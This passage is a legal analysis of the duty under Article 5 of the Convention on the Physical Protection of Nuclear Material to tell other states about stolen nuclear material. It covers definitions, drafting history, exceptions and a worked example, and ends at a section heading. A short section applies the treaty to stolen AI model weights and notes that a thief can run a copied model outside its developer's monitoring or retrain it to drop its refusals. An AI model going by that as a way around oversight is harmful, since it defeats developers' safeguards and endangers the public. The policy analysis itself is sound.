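# The Duty to Tell Other States about Stolen Nuclear Material under Article 5 of the CPPNM, and What It Offers for Stolen AI Model Weights

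## What the Convention is and what it covers

*The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (CPPNM) is a treaty about protecting the plutonium and uranium that states use for peaceful purposes, and about governments' duties to one another when someone steals it. Government delegates adopted it in Vienna on 26 October 1979. Parties undertake to protect nuclear material on international journeys, to make its theft a crime under their own law, to prosecute or extradite suspects, and to help each other recover stolen material. Article 5 also requires a party to take steps to inform other states that appear to it to be concerned by a theft. In 2005 the parties amended the treaty, chiefly to require protection of domestic material and nuclear facilities and to add duties about sabotage. Some parties have not accepted the amendment, so the original text (the 1979 Convention) and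 the amended text (the amended Convention, or A/CPPNM) are both in force.

### Physical protection, and why a theft concerns other states

Physical protection means the fences, guards, alarms and staff checks that keep people from stealing or sabotaging nuclear material. It is separate from nuclear safety, which deals with accidents, and from safeguards, the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that a government has not diverted material to weapons.

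Annex I of the 1979 Convention sets physical protection rules for three categories of nuclear material, with stricter rules for the more dangerous ones. Category III material may be stored in any area with controlled access. Category II material needs constant surveillance by guards or electronic devices, and a physical barrier with few entrances. For Category I material, only people who have passed a trustworthiness check may enter the storage area, and the guards must stay in close communication with response forces. Category I shipments must be escorted constantly, and the sender, receiver and carrier must agree beforehand when and where responsibility changes hands.

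A state does most of this work on its own territory, and governments have wanted to keep it that way. Article 2 of the amended Convention places responsibility for a physical protection regime "entirely" with the state concerned. The case for a treaty is that a failure in one state can harm others. A thief can drive a dangerous quantity of uranium or plutonium across a border. The police of the state that lost it have no powers on the other side, and customs officers there cannot look for something nobody has told them about. Whoever ends up with the material may try to build a weapon or only threaten to use it, and the threatened government can be far from where the material was stolen.

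Such a theft could start in many states. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that 22 countries together hold hundreds of tons of uranium and plutonium in weapons programmes and civilian stocks. That figure presumably refers to material that could go into a weapon fairly directly, because ordinary reactor fuel is more widespread. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM)*, 30 parties to the Convention operate nuclear power plants.

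### What the IAEA does under this treaty

The IAEA is the depositary of the Convention, a mostly clerical role. Its Director General keeps the original, sends out certified copies, circulates the laws that parties pass to carry out the treaty, and convenes conferences of the parties. The next conference on the amended Convention will meet in Vienna in April 2027, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025). Article 22 lists seven kinds of event that the depositary must announce to all states, such as a new signature, a reservation or a withdrawal, but the list does not include a theft of nuclear material.

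Article 14 has a similar gap. A party that prosecutes an offender must normally report the final outcome to the depositary, but the article does not require a party to report that it has sent or received an Article 5 notice (a message that a state sends to another state or the IAEA to meet its duties to inform). Reporting under the treaty therefore produces no count of notices, which may help explain why no public count seems to exist.

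The Convention does not provide for inspections, according to an overview by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington. IAEA inspectors do visit nuclear sites, but under separate safeguards agreements and for a different purpose. IAEA teams also review a country's guards and fences at that country's request, and completed five such missions between July 2024 and June 2025.

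A party that suspects another of not disclosing a theft has one formal route under Article 17, which provides for consultation and, if that fails, arbitration or referral to the International Court of Justice. But parties may opt out of arbitration and the court, and NTI names 17 that have, including China, France, Pakistan and Russia.

### Dates and parties

The Convention opened for signature on 3 March 1980 and entered into force on 8 February 1987, once 21 states had ratified it. The parties adopted the amendment on 8 July 2005, but it could take effect only after two thirds of them had accepted it, which took almost eleven years. By the spring of 2016 the treaty had 152 parties, so 102 acceptances were needed. Nicaragua 
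provided the last of these on 8 April, according to an IAEA press release in the NPT Briefing Book's *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2026), and the amendment entered into force on 8 May 2016. It binds only the parties that accept it.

At the end of 2024, the 1979 Convention had 165 parties and the amended Convention had 137, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Review 2025* (2025). Both totals include Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, which joined as an organisation alongside its member states. Mongolia ratified the amendment in April 2025, raising the total for the amended Convention to 138. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* still had 138 entries in May 2026, with Mongolia the latest. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's list for the 1979 Convention had 165 parties in early 2026.

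Those two lists show that 27 states have joined the 1979 Convention but not the amendment, including Iraq, Lebanon, Tanzania and Zambia. None of the 27 operates a nuclear power plant. They have the theft duty (the duty in Article 5(2)(a) to inform others of a theft or a credible threat of one) but none of the later duties about sabotage. Iran and North Korea, which both have nuclear programmes, are on neither list and have no duties under either version.

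The totals also overstate the coverage slightly, because some parties have attached conditions. Armenia and Azerbaijan have each declared that they will not apply the treaty to the other, so on their own reading a theft in Armenia, which has a working nuclear power plant, would create no duty towards Azerbaijan. Pakistan's declaration cites Article 5 and states that information sharing under it is not to be read as serving "any political purpose". Euratom has disclaimed the articles on criminal jurisdiction and extradition, which it could hardly carry out without criminal courts, but not Article 5.

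### What counts as nuclear material

The theft duty applies only to nuclear material, and Article 1 defines that term by a short list:

- plutonium, except plutonium with more than 80% of the isotope plutonium-238
- uranium-233
- uranium enriched in the isotopes 235 or 233
- uranium with its natural mixture of isotopes, unless it is still in the form of ore or ore-residue
- any material that contains one or more of these.

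Isotopes are versions of the same element with different atomic weights. Uranium-235 is the one that sustains a chain reaction most readily, and it makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium; nearly all the rest is uranium-238. To enrich uranium is to raise the share of uranium-235. The definition in Article 1 compares two ratios, and uranium counts as enriched when

(uranium-235 + uranium-233) / uranium-238 > the natural ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238, which is about 0.0073.

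Uranium enriched to any degree is nuclear material under the Convention. Typical fuel for a power reactor contains around 4% uranium-235, which gives a ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 of about 0.042, nearly six times the natural ratio. A stolen fuel assembly is therefore covered, even though nobody could make a bomb from it without enriching the uranium much further.

The Convention does not cover a cobalt-60 source of the kind hospitals use to treat cancer with radiation, because the definition of nuclear material in Article 1 lists only uranium and plutonium. The theft of such a source therefore does not trigger Article 5, even though the source may be far more dangerous to the person who opens it than a fresh fuel assembly would be.

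| Material | Inside Article 1? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh fuel for a power reactor | Yes | Enriched uranium |
| Plutonium separated from spent reactor fuel | Yes | Far below 80% plutonium-238 |
| Natural uranium metal | Yes | Natural mixture, no longer ore |
| Uranium ore | No | Article 1 excepts ore |
| Plutonium with over 80% plutonium-238, a heat source for spacecraft | No | Article 1 excepts it |
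| Depleted uranium | No | Less uranium-235 than in nature, so neither enriched nor natural |
| Cobalt-60 source for radiotherapy | No | Neither uranium nor plutonium |

Unlike the CPPNM, the 2005 International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism applies to radioactive material in general, and its Article 7 also requires states to inform one another. But that duty depends on an offence under the same treaty, and possession is an offence only if the holder intends to kill or injure someone or to cause substantial damage to property or the environment. A scrap dealer who steals a radioactive source from a hospital for its metal would seem to trigger neither treaty.

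The definition of nuclear material in Article 1 has no minimum quantity. The categories in the annexes depend partly on amount, and the amended Convention lets a state leave low-risk material out of its protection regime, but that exemption applies only to Article 2A, the article on protection. On the plain wording, Article 5 covers the theft of a few grams of enriched uranium as well as the theft of a truckload. Whether governments treat the two alike in practice cannot be determined from the definition.

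### Military material

Neither version covers military nuclear material. The 1979 Convention excludes it indirectly. Article 2 applies the treaty to nuclear material "used for peaceful purposes", and the preamble records an understanding that military material already has stringent protection and will keep it. Article 2(5) of the amended Convention expressly excludes material "used or retained for military purposes" and any nuclear facility that contains such material. The word "retained" matters because much military material is in storage. For example, highly enriched uranium that a navy has set aside for submarine reactors is outside the treaty even before it is used.

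So if someone stole plutonium from a warhead plant, arguably the most alarming kind of theft, the state would have no duty under Article 5 to tell anyone, though it might well choose to. The state also makes the initial decision about which of its stocks are military, and apart from the optional dispute procedure in Article 17, the treaty gives other parties no way to challenge that decision.

The amended Convention also excludes the activities of armed forces during an armed conflict, to the extent that international humanitarian law governs them. This exclusion has more to do with wartime attacks on nuclear plants than with theft.

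### The 1979 text and material at home

Many summaries describe the 1979 Convention as a treaty about international transport alone. NTI's overview does so most plainly, stating that the Convention does not apply to peaceful material outside international transport. One passage in the IAEA's April 2016 press release is more precise, describing only the protection of material as limited to transport, but the release also says the amendment extends the treaty's "application" to domestic use, storage and transport. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear security agreement to enter into force* gives much the same account.

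The treaty text does not bear this out. Article 2(1) of the 1979 Convention does apply it to peaceful material in international transport. Article 2(2) then extends the treaty to peaceful material "while in domestic use, storage and transport", with three exceptions:

- Article 3, on the levels of protection during international transport
- Article 4, on the assurances that states must obtain before they export, import or allow the transit of material
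- Article 5(3), on consulting one another about the design of protection systems for international transport.

The rest of the original treaty also applies domestically, including the criminal offences in Article 7, the rules on extradition, and the duty in Article 5(2)(a) to tell other states about stolen nuclear material.

It is wrong to say that the whole 1979 Convention applied only to international transport, because the duty to tell other states about stolen material was not limited in that way. The mistake is understandable, since the treaty has "physical protection" in its title and its binding standards of physical protection covered only international transport until 2016. It is roughly right to say that the 1979 Convention required states to guard material only during international transport.

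The correction adds 29 years to the period in which to look for evidence of the duty in use, including the years after the Soviet Union broke up. Under the actual text, a theft from a laboratory or a fuel plant could have required an Article 5 notice from February 1987 onwards, in any state that was a party at the time. On the transport-only reading, such a theft could not have required one before May 2016, leaving only a decade of practice to examine.

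### Model weights

A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers (billions or more in large models) that training adjusts until the model performs well, which are stored in computer files. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power and a great deal of money, but someone who copies the finished files needs only enough hardware to run them, and can then use the model without its developer's monitoring or retrain it to drop its refusals. Weight theft here means copying weights out of their holder's control without authorisation. People who worry about it look to nuclear treaties because both problems involve something small and portable that is very hard to make, a theft in one country that could lead to harm in another, and a victim with reasons to keep quiet. For nuclear material such as plutonium, governments responded with a written duty to tell each other.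 The obvious weakness in the comparison is that a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so there may be nothing to recover.

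## What Article 5 requires, clause by clause

Article 5 of the amended Convention contains three duties to inform other states. One covers theft, and the other two, which the parties added in 2005, cover sabotage. A state that knows of a credible threat of sabotage in another state must act to warn that state. A state where sabotage has happened must inform the states likely to suffer radiological effects. Two unofficial copies of the amended treaty, the *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2005) and the Centre for International Law's *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2005), give the same wording for all three. The theft duty reads almost as it did in 1979, so most of what follows about theft also applies to the 27 states that have not accepted the amendment.

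| | Theft duty, Article 5(2)(a) | Threat of sabotage abroad, Article 5(3)(a) | Sabotage at home, Article 5(3)(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Theft, robbery or other unlawful taking of nuclear material, or a credible threat of it | Knowledge of a credible threat of sabotage in another state | Sabotage that is likely to affect other states radiologically |
| Which state has the duty | Any party | The party that knows of the threat | The party where the sabotage happened |
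| What that state judges for itself | Which other states are concerned | Which steps are appropriate | Whether other states are likely to be affected |
| What it must do | Take appropriate steps to inform | Decide on appropriate steps to inform | Take appropriate steps to inform |
| Whom it must inform | States "which appear to it to be concerned" | The threatened state | States "likely to be radiologically affected" |
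| Whether it must tell the IAEA | Where appropriate | Where appropriate | Where appropriate |
| How fast | As soon as possible | As soon as possible | As soon as possible |
| Other limits | Article 6; perhaps also national law and what is feasible, from the opening words of Article 5(2) | Article 6; national law; what is feasible; other international obligations | The same as for a threat abroad |

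Article 5 uses the word "shall" for all three duties, so they are obligations. But it does not set a deadline in hours or days, prescribe a form for the message, list what the message must contain, or set a minimum quantity of nuclear material.

### How the duties differ

The duty to report a theft falls on "a State Party", which can be a state other than the one that lost the material. If customs officers in one country seize uranium and learn that it was stolen in another, then on the plain wording their state has its own duty to inform the states it thinks are concerned, including the one that lost the uranium.

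The "other States" that a party must inform include those that have not joined the treaty. A party that lost plutonium near the Iranian border, for example, could not leave Iran out solely because Iran is not a party. If Iran were left out, however, it could not use the treaty's dispute procedure, which is open only to parties.

Article 5 does not define "concerned". The term might cover a neighbour, a country on a known smuggling route, the supplier of the fuel, or a government that the thieves have threatened. The informing state decides which states are concerned, but the general law of treaties requires it to do so in good faith. It could not honestly decide that a neighbour is unconcerned while its own police are following the thieves towards that neighbour's border.

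The duty is weaker for a threat of sabotage in another state. A state that knows of such a threat "shall decide on appropriate steps" to inform the threatened state. It probably cannot decide to do nothing, because the steps must be taken in order to inform. But it could choose an indirect route, such as passing the warning through a third government to protect an informant. The phrase "as soon as possible" applies to informing the other state, and the decision that comes before it has no time limit.

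Under Article 5(3), one sabotage duty covers threats in other states and the other covers sabotage that has already happened. A state that learns of a credible plot to sabotage its own reactor therefore has no duty under Article 5 to warn its neighbours. A credible threat of theft, by contrast, triggers the theft duty wherever the material is.

Article 1 defines sabotage as any deliberate act against a nuclear facility or nuclear material that "could" endanger people or the environment through radiation. An attack can count as sabotage even if it fails, and a cyberattack on a reactor's cooling controls would probably qualify. But the attacked state must inform other states only if it thinks radiation is likely to affect them. This clause does not entitle a neighbour to notice of a failed attack, even if the neighbour runs a reactor of the same design and fears the same attackers.

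The duty to inform other states after sabotage is "without prejudice" to the attacked state's other obligations, so a state could satisfy Article 5 and still have further duties under another treaty. The most relevant treaty is probably the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires notice of accidents whose radioactive releases may cross a border.

The rules on practical help also differ between theft and sabotage. After a theft, the states concerned must "render assistance, if requested" and ensure the return of stolen material that they recover. After sabotage or a threat of it, a party that receives a request for help must promptly decide whether it can help and tell the requesting state, so it can comply by promptly refusing.

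### Whether the theft duty depends on a request

Under Article 5(2), when someone steals nuclear material or credibly threatens to, parties have a general duty to provide co-operation and assistance in recovering and protecting it "to any State that so requests". The words "In particular" then introduce sub-paragraph (a), which contains the duty to inform other States of a theft. A government that wanted to stay silent could argue that everything after "In particular" is an example of the general duty, so it need not inform any State that has not asked.

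The wording of the sub-paragraphs counts against this reading. A state cannot ask about a theft it has not heard of, so a duty that depended on a request would not apply in the cases where a warning is most useful. The theft duty also specifies that notice goes to the states that appear to be concerned, a test that would be largely unnecessary if notice went only to states that had asked. Sub-paragraph (b) requires assistance "if requested", which would be redundant if the whole paragraph already depended on a request.

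The drafting history supports the same reading. The main source is the IAEA's *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (1982), which collects the official documents of the negotiations. A February 1979 draft already contained the duty to inform concerned states, in nearly its final wording. The opening of that draft provided for parties to assist one another automatically, and mentioned a request only for "any other State". On 18 October 1979 the delegates sent the opening of paragraph 2 back to the drafting committee and approved the rest of Article 5. They adopted the general request condition five days later.

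The condition came from Euratom. The European Commission's *Participation Euratom in the International Convention on the Physical Protection* (December 1979) explains that the Council of Ministers had told the Commission to make co-operation and assistance under the "first paragraph" of Article 5(2) depend on a request. The Commission proposed an amendment to do this, and it became the basis for the final wording. The paper does not mention the duty to inform. A determined opponent could still argue that informing is a form of co-operation, which the Commission also wanted to depend on a request.

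The better reading is that only assistance, not notice, depends on a request. This reading rests mainly on the text because the negotiating record is thin. In 1977 the IAEA's legal director told delegates that full summary records would cost too much, so the surviving record of the debates is mostly a rapporteur's daily notes, which often list points without naming the speaker. *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material 1979*, a 2002 commentary for Commonwealth governments, cautions that the published documents are not a clear guide to interpretation.

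If the request condition does not apply to the theft duty, the other limits in the opening words, national law and "the maximum feasible extent", may not apply to it either. This makes little practical difference, because Article 6 has its own exception for national law and "appropriate steps" already allows for limits on what a government can do.

### Whether an unexplained loss counts

The theft duty arises when there is a "theft, robbery or other unlawful taking", so somebody must have taken the material. Yet the first sign of a theft is often only that there is less material in stock than recorded, which can have innocent explanations. Measurements are imprecise, clerks make mistakes, and in plants that process uranium or plutonium as powder or liquid, some of it sticks in pipes and filters.

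The treaty distinguishes loss from theft. Article 2A(1)(b) requires a state to have rapid measures to locate and, where appropriate, recover "missing or stolen" nuclear material, and to act under Article 5 when the material is outside its territory. The drafters of the amendment included missing material in this article on protection but did not add it to the duty to tell other states about theft. Article 5(2)(b) mentions missing material, but only material that has gone missing as a consequence of an unlawful taking or a threat of one.

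The negotiating history of the original treaty supports the narrow reading. The United States' draft of August 1977 would have required notice of "a loss or theft". By February 1979 the clause no longer included the word "loss". On 23 October 1979 one delegate objected to the word "missing" in a bracketed passage in the opening of Article 5(2), and the adopted opening does not contain that word. The negotiating record includes no reason for the objection.

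An unexplained loss therefore does not trigger the theft duty by itself. If the missing material turns up abroad, however, Article 2A requires the state that lost it to act under Article 5, apparently even if nobody has proved a theft. The theft duty also sets no standard of proof. It presumably begins once theft is the most likely explanation, because a state that waited for a conviction could hardly claim to have informed others "as soon as possible". But the state that lost the material is the one that investigates, and it can keep calling the shortfall an accounting problem for some time before anyone outside could show otherwise. This may be the most important limit on the theft duty, because a government can use it without invoking any exception.

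### What makes a threat credible

The Convention does not define a credible threat, and it uses the word "threat" in two senses. In Article 7, on criminal offences, a threat is something a person communicates, such as a threat to steal nuclear material to force a government to act. In Fundamental Principle G, under which physical protection should rest on "the State's current evaluation of the threat", the word means danger.

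Article 5 makes more sense if "threat" has the second meaning. Its stated aims for exchanging information include protecting threatened material, and the warning about sabotage abroad is meant to prevent the sabotage. Most thieves do not announce their plans, so if only a spoken or written threat counted, a state that uncovered a secret plot would have no duty to tell anyone until the plotters made a demand or carried out the theft.

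A threat of theft triggers the duty only if it is "credible". On 23 October 1979 a working group of France, India, Sweden and the United States proposed replacing "credible threat" with "possibility". After what the rapporteur called a lengthy discussion, the delegates went back to "credible threat", so a bare possibility is probably not enough. An anonymous call that names no site, date or method would seldom qualify, but a police recording of a vault technician offering uranium to a buyer would. Between those cases, the state that holds the information has to judge, and two states could assess the same report differently in good faith.

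### What a state may withhold

During the first discussion of Article 5, in November 1977, delegates pointed out that it raised questions of confidentiality that belonged in a separate article. That became Article 6. Its second paragraph provides that the Convention does not require a party to give information if

- national law does not permit the party to communicate it
- it would jeopardise the security of the state concerned
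- it would jeopardise the physical protection of nuclear material or nuclear facilities.

The delegates added the security of the state on 19 October 1979, a week before they adopted the treaty.

The exception for national law is unusually generous. A state normally cannot cite its own law to excuse breaking a treaty, but this treaty allows it. Under Fundamental Principle L, states should also have rules to keep secret any information whose disclosure could compromise physical protection. A government with a broad secrecy law could follow that principle and cite the same law as its reason for telling a neighbour little.

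But Article 6(2) excuses a state from giving particular *information*, not from sending a notice altogether. A state can withhold how the thieves got past the alarms and still report that 2 kg of uranium is gone. The exception removes the whole notice only where the state's law makes the theft itself a secret, or where news of the theft would itself do the damage. The two exceptions about jeopardy also lack the phrases "appear to it" and "in its view", which the drafters used in Article 5 where they wanted a state to judge for itself. If a dispute reached arbitration, the arbitrator could therefore ask whether disclosure would have caused harm.

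Under Article 6(1), a party that receives information in confidence from another party may pass it to third parties only with the sender's consent. This could conflict with the duty to inform other states of a theft. If State A confidentially tells State B about a theft, and B finds that the thieves have moved on to State C, then C is plainly concerned and B must inform it, but B needs A's consent to pass on what A told it. B could presumably share what its own police discovered, but separating that from A's information may delay the search.

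Article 14(3) contains another exception: when the suspect and the material both stay in the country where the offence happened, that country need not provide information about the criminal proceedings. The United States proposed the clause in October 1979 to reassure governments that feared interference in their courts. Some delegates disliked it, and the rapporteur recorded the point that if the meeting adopted it, Article 5(2) "must remain intact". The exception covers only information about proceedings against a suspect, not the fact that someone has stolen nuclear material.

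### Enforcement, and how binding the duty is

Under Article 17, a party that believes another has broken Article 5 can demand consultations before any arbitration or court case, and no party can opt out of these consultations. The arbitration option exists partly because Euratom, as an organisation, cannot appear before the International Court of Justice. If the two sides cannot agree within six months on how to organise an arbitration, either may ask the President of the court or the UN Secretary-General to appoint the arbitrators.

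Argentina opted out of both arbitration and the court in 1989, according to a status list from the IAEA (1991), and a later IAEA list shows that China did the same. China extended its reservation to Macao in 2018, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. An opt-out also frees other parties from the excluded procedure in disputes with the state that made the reservation, so neither China nor a neighbour could take the other to court for concealing a theft.

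Even between two states that accept both procedures, Article 17 is of little use during an emergency, though it can make concealing a theft embarrassing afterwards. Six months can pass before anyone appoints an arbitrator, while a search for stolen uranium is likely to be most useful in the first hours and days. A state that was not told about the theft must also find out some other way before it can complain.

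Reservations to other articles can also affect the duty to tell other states about a theft. The Commonwealth commentary records that in 2002 Pakistan did not consider itself bound by Article 2(2), the 1979 Convention's paragraph on domestic material. On that view, a theft from one of Pakistan's own laboratories would not have triggered the duty. Seventeen parties objected. Pakistan has since accepted the amendment, which covers domestic and international material in a single paragraph, so it is unclear how much of the reservation still applies.

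The same commentary covers Articles 5 and 6 in one sentence, which lists their subjects. In a passage on help with criminal proceedings, it adds that the treaty's other duties to co-operate also depend on each party's own law and procedure, and on "what is practicable". It also says that mainly the criminal provisions apply in domestic matters. That seems to understate the treaty's scope, because Article 2(2) left the theft duty in force for domestic material as well. As early as November 1977, one point in the negotiators' debate was that "as appropriate" and "to the maximum feasible extent" significantly modified the obligations in Article 5(2), and the draft they were discussing was stricter than the final text.

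The duty to tell other states about a theft is binding, but it leaves a government a great deal of choice. A government clearly breaches it if it knows of a theft, believes that another state is concerned, has no ground under Article 6 for silence, and takes no step to tell that state. A government that sent a late or vague message would be much harder to fault.

### An example: 2 kg of missing uranium

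Suppose State A has a civilian research reactor 40 km from its border with State B, and both states are parties to the amended Convention. On Monday morning, a stock check finds that 2 kg of fresh, highly enriched uranium fuel (at least 20% of the uranium is uranium-235) is missing.

Annex II puts this fuel in Category II, which for highly enriched uranium runs from more than 1 kg to less than 5 kg. The category affects how well A should have guarded the fuel, but not A's duty to tell other states about the theft. That duty applies even though 2 kg is far less than the 25 kg of uranium-235 that the IAEA uses as its rough measure for one bomb. Small thefts still matter because a buyer may be collecting material from several sellers.

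On Monday A knows only that the fuel is missing. Article 2A requires it to start looking quickly. The duty to tell other states about a theft has probably not begun, because a technician may have put the fuel in the wrong store. A may tell B anyway, which would be sensible because the border is less than an hour's drive away. A's safeguards agreement with the IAEA may separately require it to report the loss.

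On Wednesday investigators find a cut seal and camera footage of a technician carrying a container to his car on Saturday night. He has not been home since. State A now knows of an unlawful taking, so the theft duty applies.

State A must

- take appropriate steps to inform B as soon as possible, since it could not honestly think B unconcerned when the technician has had four days to drive 40 km
- consider whether other states are concerned, and inform those that it thinks are, for example a third country where the technician has family
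- consider whether it is appropriate to inform the IAEA and other relevant international organisations, such as Interpol
- co-operate as far as is feasible and its law allows if B asks for help in protecting or recovering the fuel.

State A may choose

- whether to telephone, send a diplomatic note or use a police channel
- how much to say in the first message, although B's border guards can do little without a description of the container
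- whether to mark the information as confidential, which would stop B from passing it on without A's consent
- whether to withhold the details of how the technician defeated the alarm, if revealing them would endanger other stocks
- whether to tell the public.

If the police had instead found the technician at home on Wednesday with all 2 kg in his garage, A could reasonably conclude that no other state was concerned. A would then have no one to inform under the theft duty, and other governments might never learn of the theft. If B's officers found the fuel on their side of the border, B would have to ensure its return.

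### The same reactor after sabotage

Now suppose that nobody has taken any fuel, but A's security service learns of a plot to blow up the reactor's cooling system. Article 5 does not require A to warn B, even though B is 40 km away, because the threat is in A's own territory. If B's intelligence service hears of the plot first, B must decide on appropriate steps to inform A. B may conceal its source and choose the channel.

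If the bomb goes off, A must judge whether any other state is likely to be radiologically affected. Research reactors are usually much smaller than power reactors, and if the building holds and the fuel stays covered with water, A may reasonably decide that radiation will not reach the border. A would then have no duty under Article 5 to tell B about the attack. If the building is breached and radioactive smoke is drifting towards B, A must take appropriate steps to inform B as soon as possible.

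The wind could also carry the smoke away from B and towards State C, 100 km away in another direction. C would then be entitled to a notice and B might not be, even though B is much closer. After the theft the reverse was true, because the duty depended on where the technician could have driven. If the bombers also took fuel, both duties would apply, and A would have to work out separately which states the radiation might reach and which the thieves might reach.

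B may ask C for help, such as radiation monitoring teams. C does not have to provide it, but must promptly decide whether it can and on what terms, and tell B.

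## What the 2005 amendment changed and what negotiators left out

The 2005 amendment barely altered the theft duty. It added the sabotage duties, changed whom a state must name as its contact, and tightened the rules on confidential information. The table compares the 1979 text with the IAEA's text of the amendment.

| Subject | 1979 Convention | Amended Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Office that each state must name | A "central authority and point of contact" responsible for physical protection and for co-ordinating recovery and response | A "point of contact" for all matters within the Convention's scope |
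| States to inform of a theft or credible threat | Those that appear to be concerned | The same |
| Organisations to inform of a theft, where appropriate | "international organizations" | The IAEA and "other relevant international organizations" |
| Return of stolen or missing material | Parties must ensure it | Parties must ensure it for "recovered" material |
| Sabotage, or a threat of it in another state | No duty to inform | Two new duties to inform |
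| Outside advice on protecting material in international transport | Parties "shall" consult, as appropriate | The same |
| Outside advice on protecting domestic material and facilities | Not mentioned | A party "may" consult |
| Information received in confidence | The recipient must protect it | The recipient must also get the sender's consent before passing it on |

The word "recovered" addresses Switzerland's objection, raised in August 1977, that a duty to return material implied that someone would always find it.

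The change to the point of contact could matter more in an emergency. The 1979 text requires the office that a state names to others to be the one responsible for running a search, whereas under the amended text a state could name a foreign ministry office instead. Article 2A requires each state to have a competent authority for its physical protection laws, but not to tell other states which office that is. The drafters probably wanted one point of contact for everything the treaty now covers, including sabotage and nuclear facilities. But a caller reporting stolen uranium at night may reach someone who has to find the right people first.

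### The stricter draft of 1977

The draft that the United States put forward in 1977 contained the strictest version of the duty to tell other states about theft. It is in the IAEA's 1982 volume of negotiating documents. Delegates discussed Article 5 on 2 November and the next day set up a working group on technical issues, chaired by R.J.S. Harry of the Netherlands. By 10 November the group had produced a softer clause, close to the final one.

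| Question | United States draft | Working group, 10 November 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| When does the duty begin? | When a state "knows of, or has reason to know" of the event | No test of knowledge |
| Which events count? | Loss, theft, the risk of either, or a threat to material, a facility or a transport | Unlawful taking of material, or a threat to it |
| What must the state do? | "immediately notify" | "take appropriate steps to inform as soon as possible" |
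| Which states must it tell? | "other concerned States" | Other states "which appear to it to be concerned" |

Under the American wording, a government could have broken the duty through inattention, for example if its police had a report of stolen uranium and nobody passed it on. The adopted clause lacks that wording, so a government that overlooked a theft has at least an arguable excuse. The adopted clause also leaves whom to tell to the government's own assessment, whereas the American wording made it a question of fact on which an arbitrator could disagree with the government.

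The rapporteur's notes of 10 November do not explain the softer wording, but the notes of the earlier debate record the view that Article 5 should have a narrower scope and more flexible measures. Several governments had also complained in writing about the paragraph, though mainly about its duties to offer and accept help. Poland thought those duties had an "excessive obligatory character", and South Africa objected that nobody could force a state to accept assistance. The working group may have loosened the whole paragraph to meet these complaints, but that is a guess. The looseness was at least partly deliberate, because Harry reported in April 1978 that his group had introduced flexibility "where desirable" through phrases such as "as appropriate".

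A Dutch objection is a better clue to why the word "loss" disappeared. On 28 October 1977 the Netherlands warned that the word could cover the normal losses of a processing plant, and even the changes that nuclear material undergoes inside a reactor. It preferred "unauthorized removal". Thirteen days later the working group's clause no longer mentioned loss. If that objection was the reason, the drafters were trying to keep routine shortfalls out of the treaty, and letting governments call a suspicious shortfall an accounting problem was a side effect.

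The drafters did strengthen the duty on returning stolen material by changing "expedite" to "ensure". In September 1977, India had proposed adding "during international transport" to the theft clause, which would have meant that a theft from a laboratory or fuel plant required no notice. Belgium, India and the Soviet Union still had reservations about Article 5(2) in February 1979, and Belgium's concerned the scope of the treaty. The drafters declined to narrow the clause as India had proposed, and the final text applied the theft duty to domestic material too.

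On the opening day of negotiations, the chairman identified two camps. One wanted the treaty to cover nuclear material and facilities wherever they were, and the other wanted it to cover only international transport. By April 1978, negotiators had dropped facilities from the draft clause on informing other states, leaving only material. The 2005 amendment brought facilities back, but with a narrower duty to warn than the United States had proposed in 1977. The American draft would have required a state to notify others of a threat to its own reactor, a requirement the amended Convention does not include.

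This history is good evidence that delegates intended to leave more to the informing state, because they had a stricter text in front of them and chose a looser one. It is weaker evidence of their reasons, because the rapporteur usually recorded arguments without saying who made them. It cannot show what governments did after a theft. A government that must only take "appropriate steps" may still telephone its neighbours within the hour, and a government determined to keep quiet could have done so even under a duty to notify "immediately". Evidence of what governments did has to come from the messages themselves, or from governments that sent or received them.

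### Reports and outside checks

The American draft, the strictest version of the clause, required states to notify international organisations only "as appropriate". Like the text that delegates adopted, it did not require them to report every theft to the IAEA or any other central body.

Some governments wanted a more organised system. In August 1977 Finland asked for detailed rules on how authorities would communicate, particularly about international shipments. It suggested that the IAEA might recommend standard forms of communication and keep a record of the responsible authorities. In the November debate a delegate proposed a central mechanism, perhaps the IAEA, for circulating the names of contacts. The treaty adopted little of this. A state may send its contact details through the IAEA or directly to the other parties, and there is no standard form.

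The treaty requires parties to report the outcome of prosecutions to the depositary, but this requirement was in doubt for a time. Drafts from November 1977 and April 1978 contained two alternatives. In one, parties would report to the IAEA or the United Nations, and in the other, only to the states concerned. Italy had already questioned whether reporting to international organisations went beyond the treaty's aims.

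The idea of outside checks made less progress. In November 1977 someone suggested that the IAEA might help supervise international transport. In April 1978 delegates listed "the possibility of IAEA verification of national measures" for physical protection among the major unresolved issues. Neither idea is in the Convention, and the meeting notes do not link either to a particular government.

The related debates suggest two reasons for the reluctance. One was secrecy. During the discussion of Article 3, delegates asked for wording that would spare states from disclosing details of their security measures, and the working group added it to its draft. The other was that governments did not want to judge whether each other's precautions were adequate. One objection to the rules on exports and imports was that they might require this. The April 1978 draft required an exporting state to have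 "assured itself" that material would be protected in transit. By February 1979 the state needed only to have "received assurances", so it could rely on another government's word.

Delegates also disagreed about whether to make the IAEA's recommendations on physical protection binding. Some wanted a stronger commitment to them, but others objected that the recommendations were not permanent and that Latin American states had not helped write them. The 1979 Convention instead set its own levels of protection for international transport, and the preamble added in 2005 treats international recommendations only as guidance.

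A spring 1985 article in the IAEA Bulletin described physical protection as "entirely within the domestic jurisdiction of States", while accepting that some issues needed joint action. The 2005 amendment also used the word "entirely" to describe a state's responsibility for its own protection regime.

### From 1999 to July 2005

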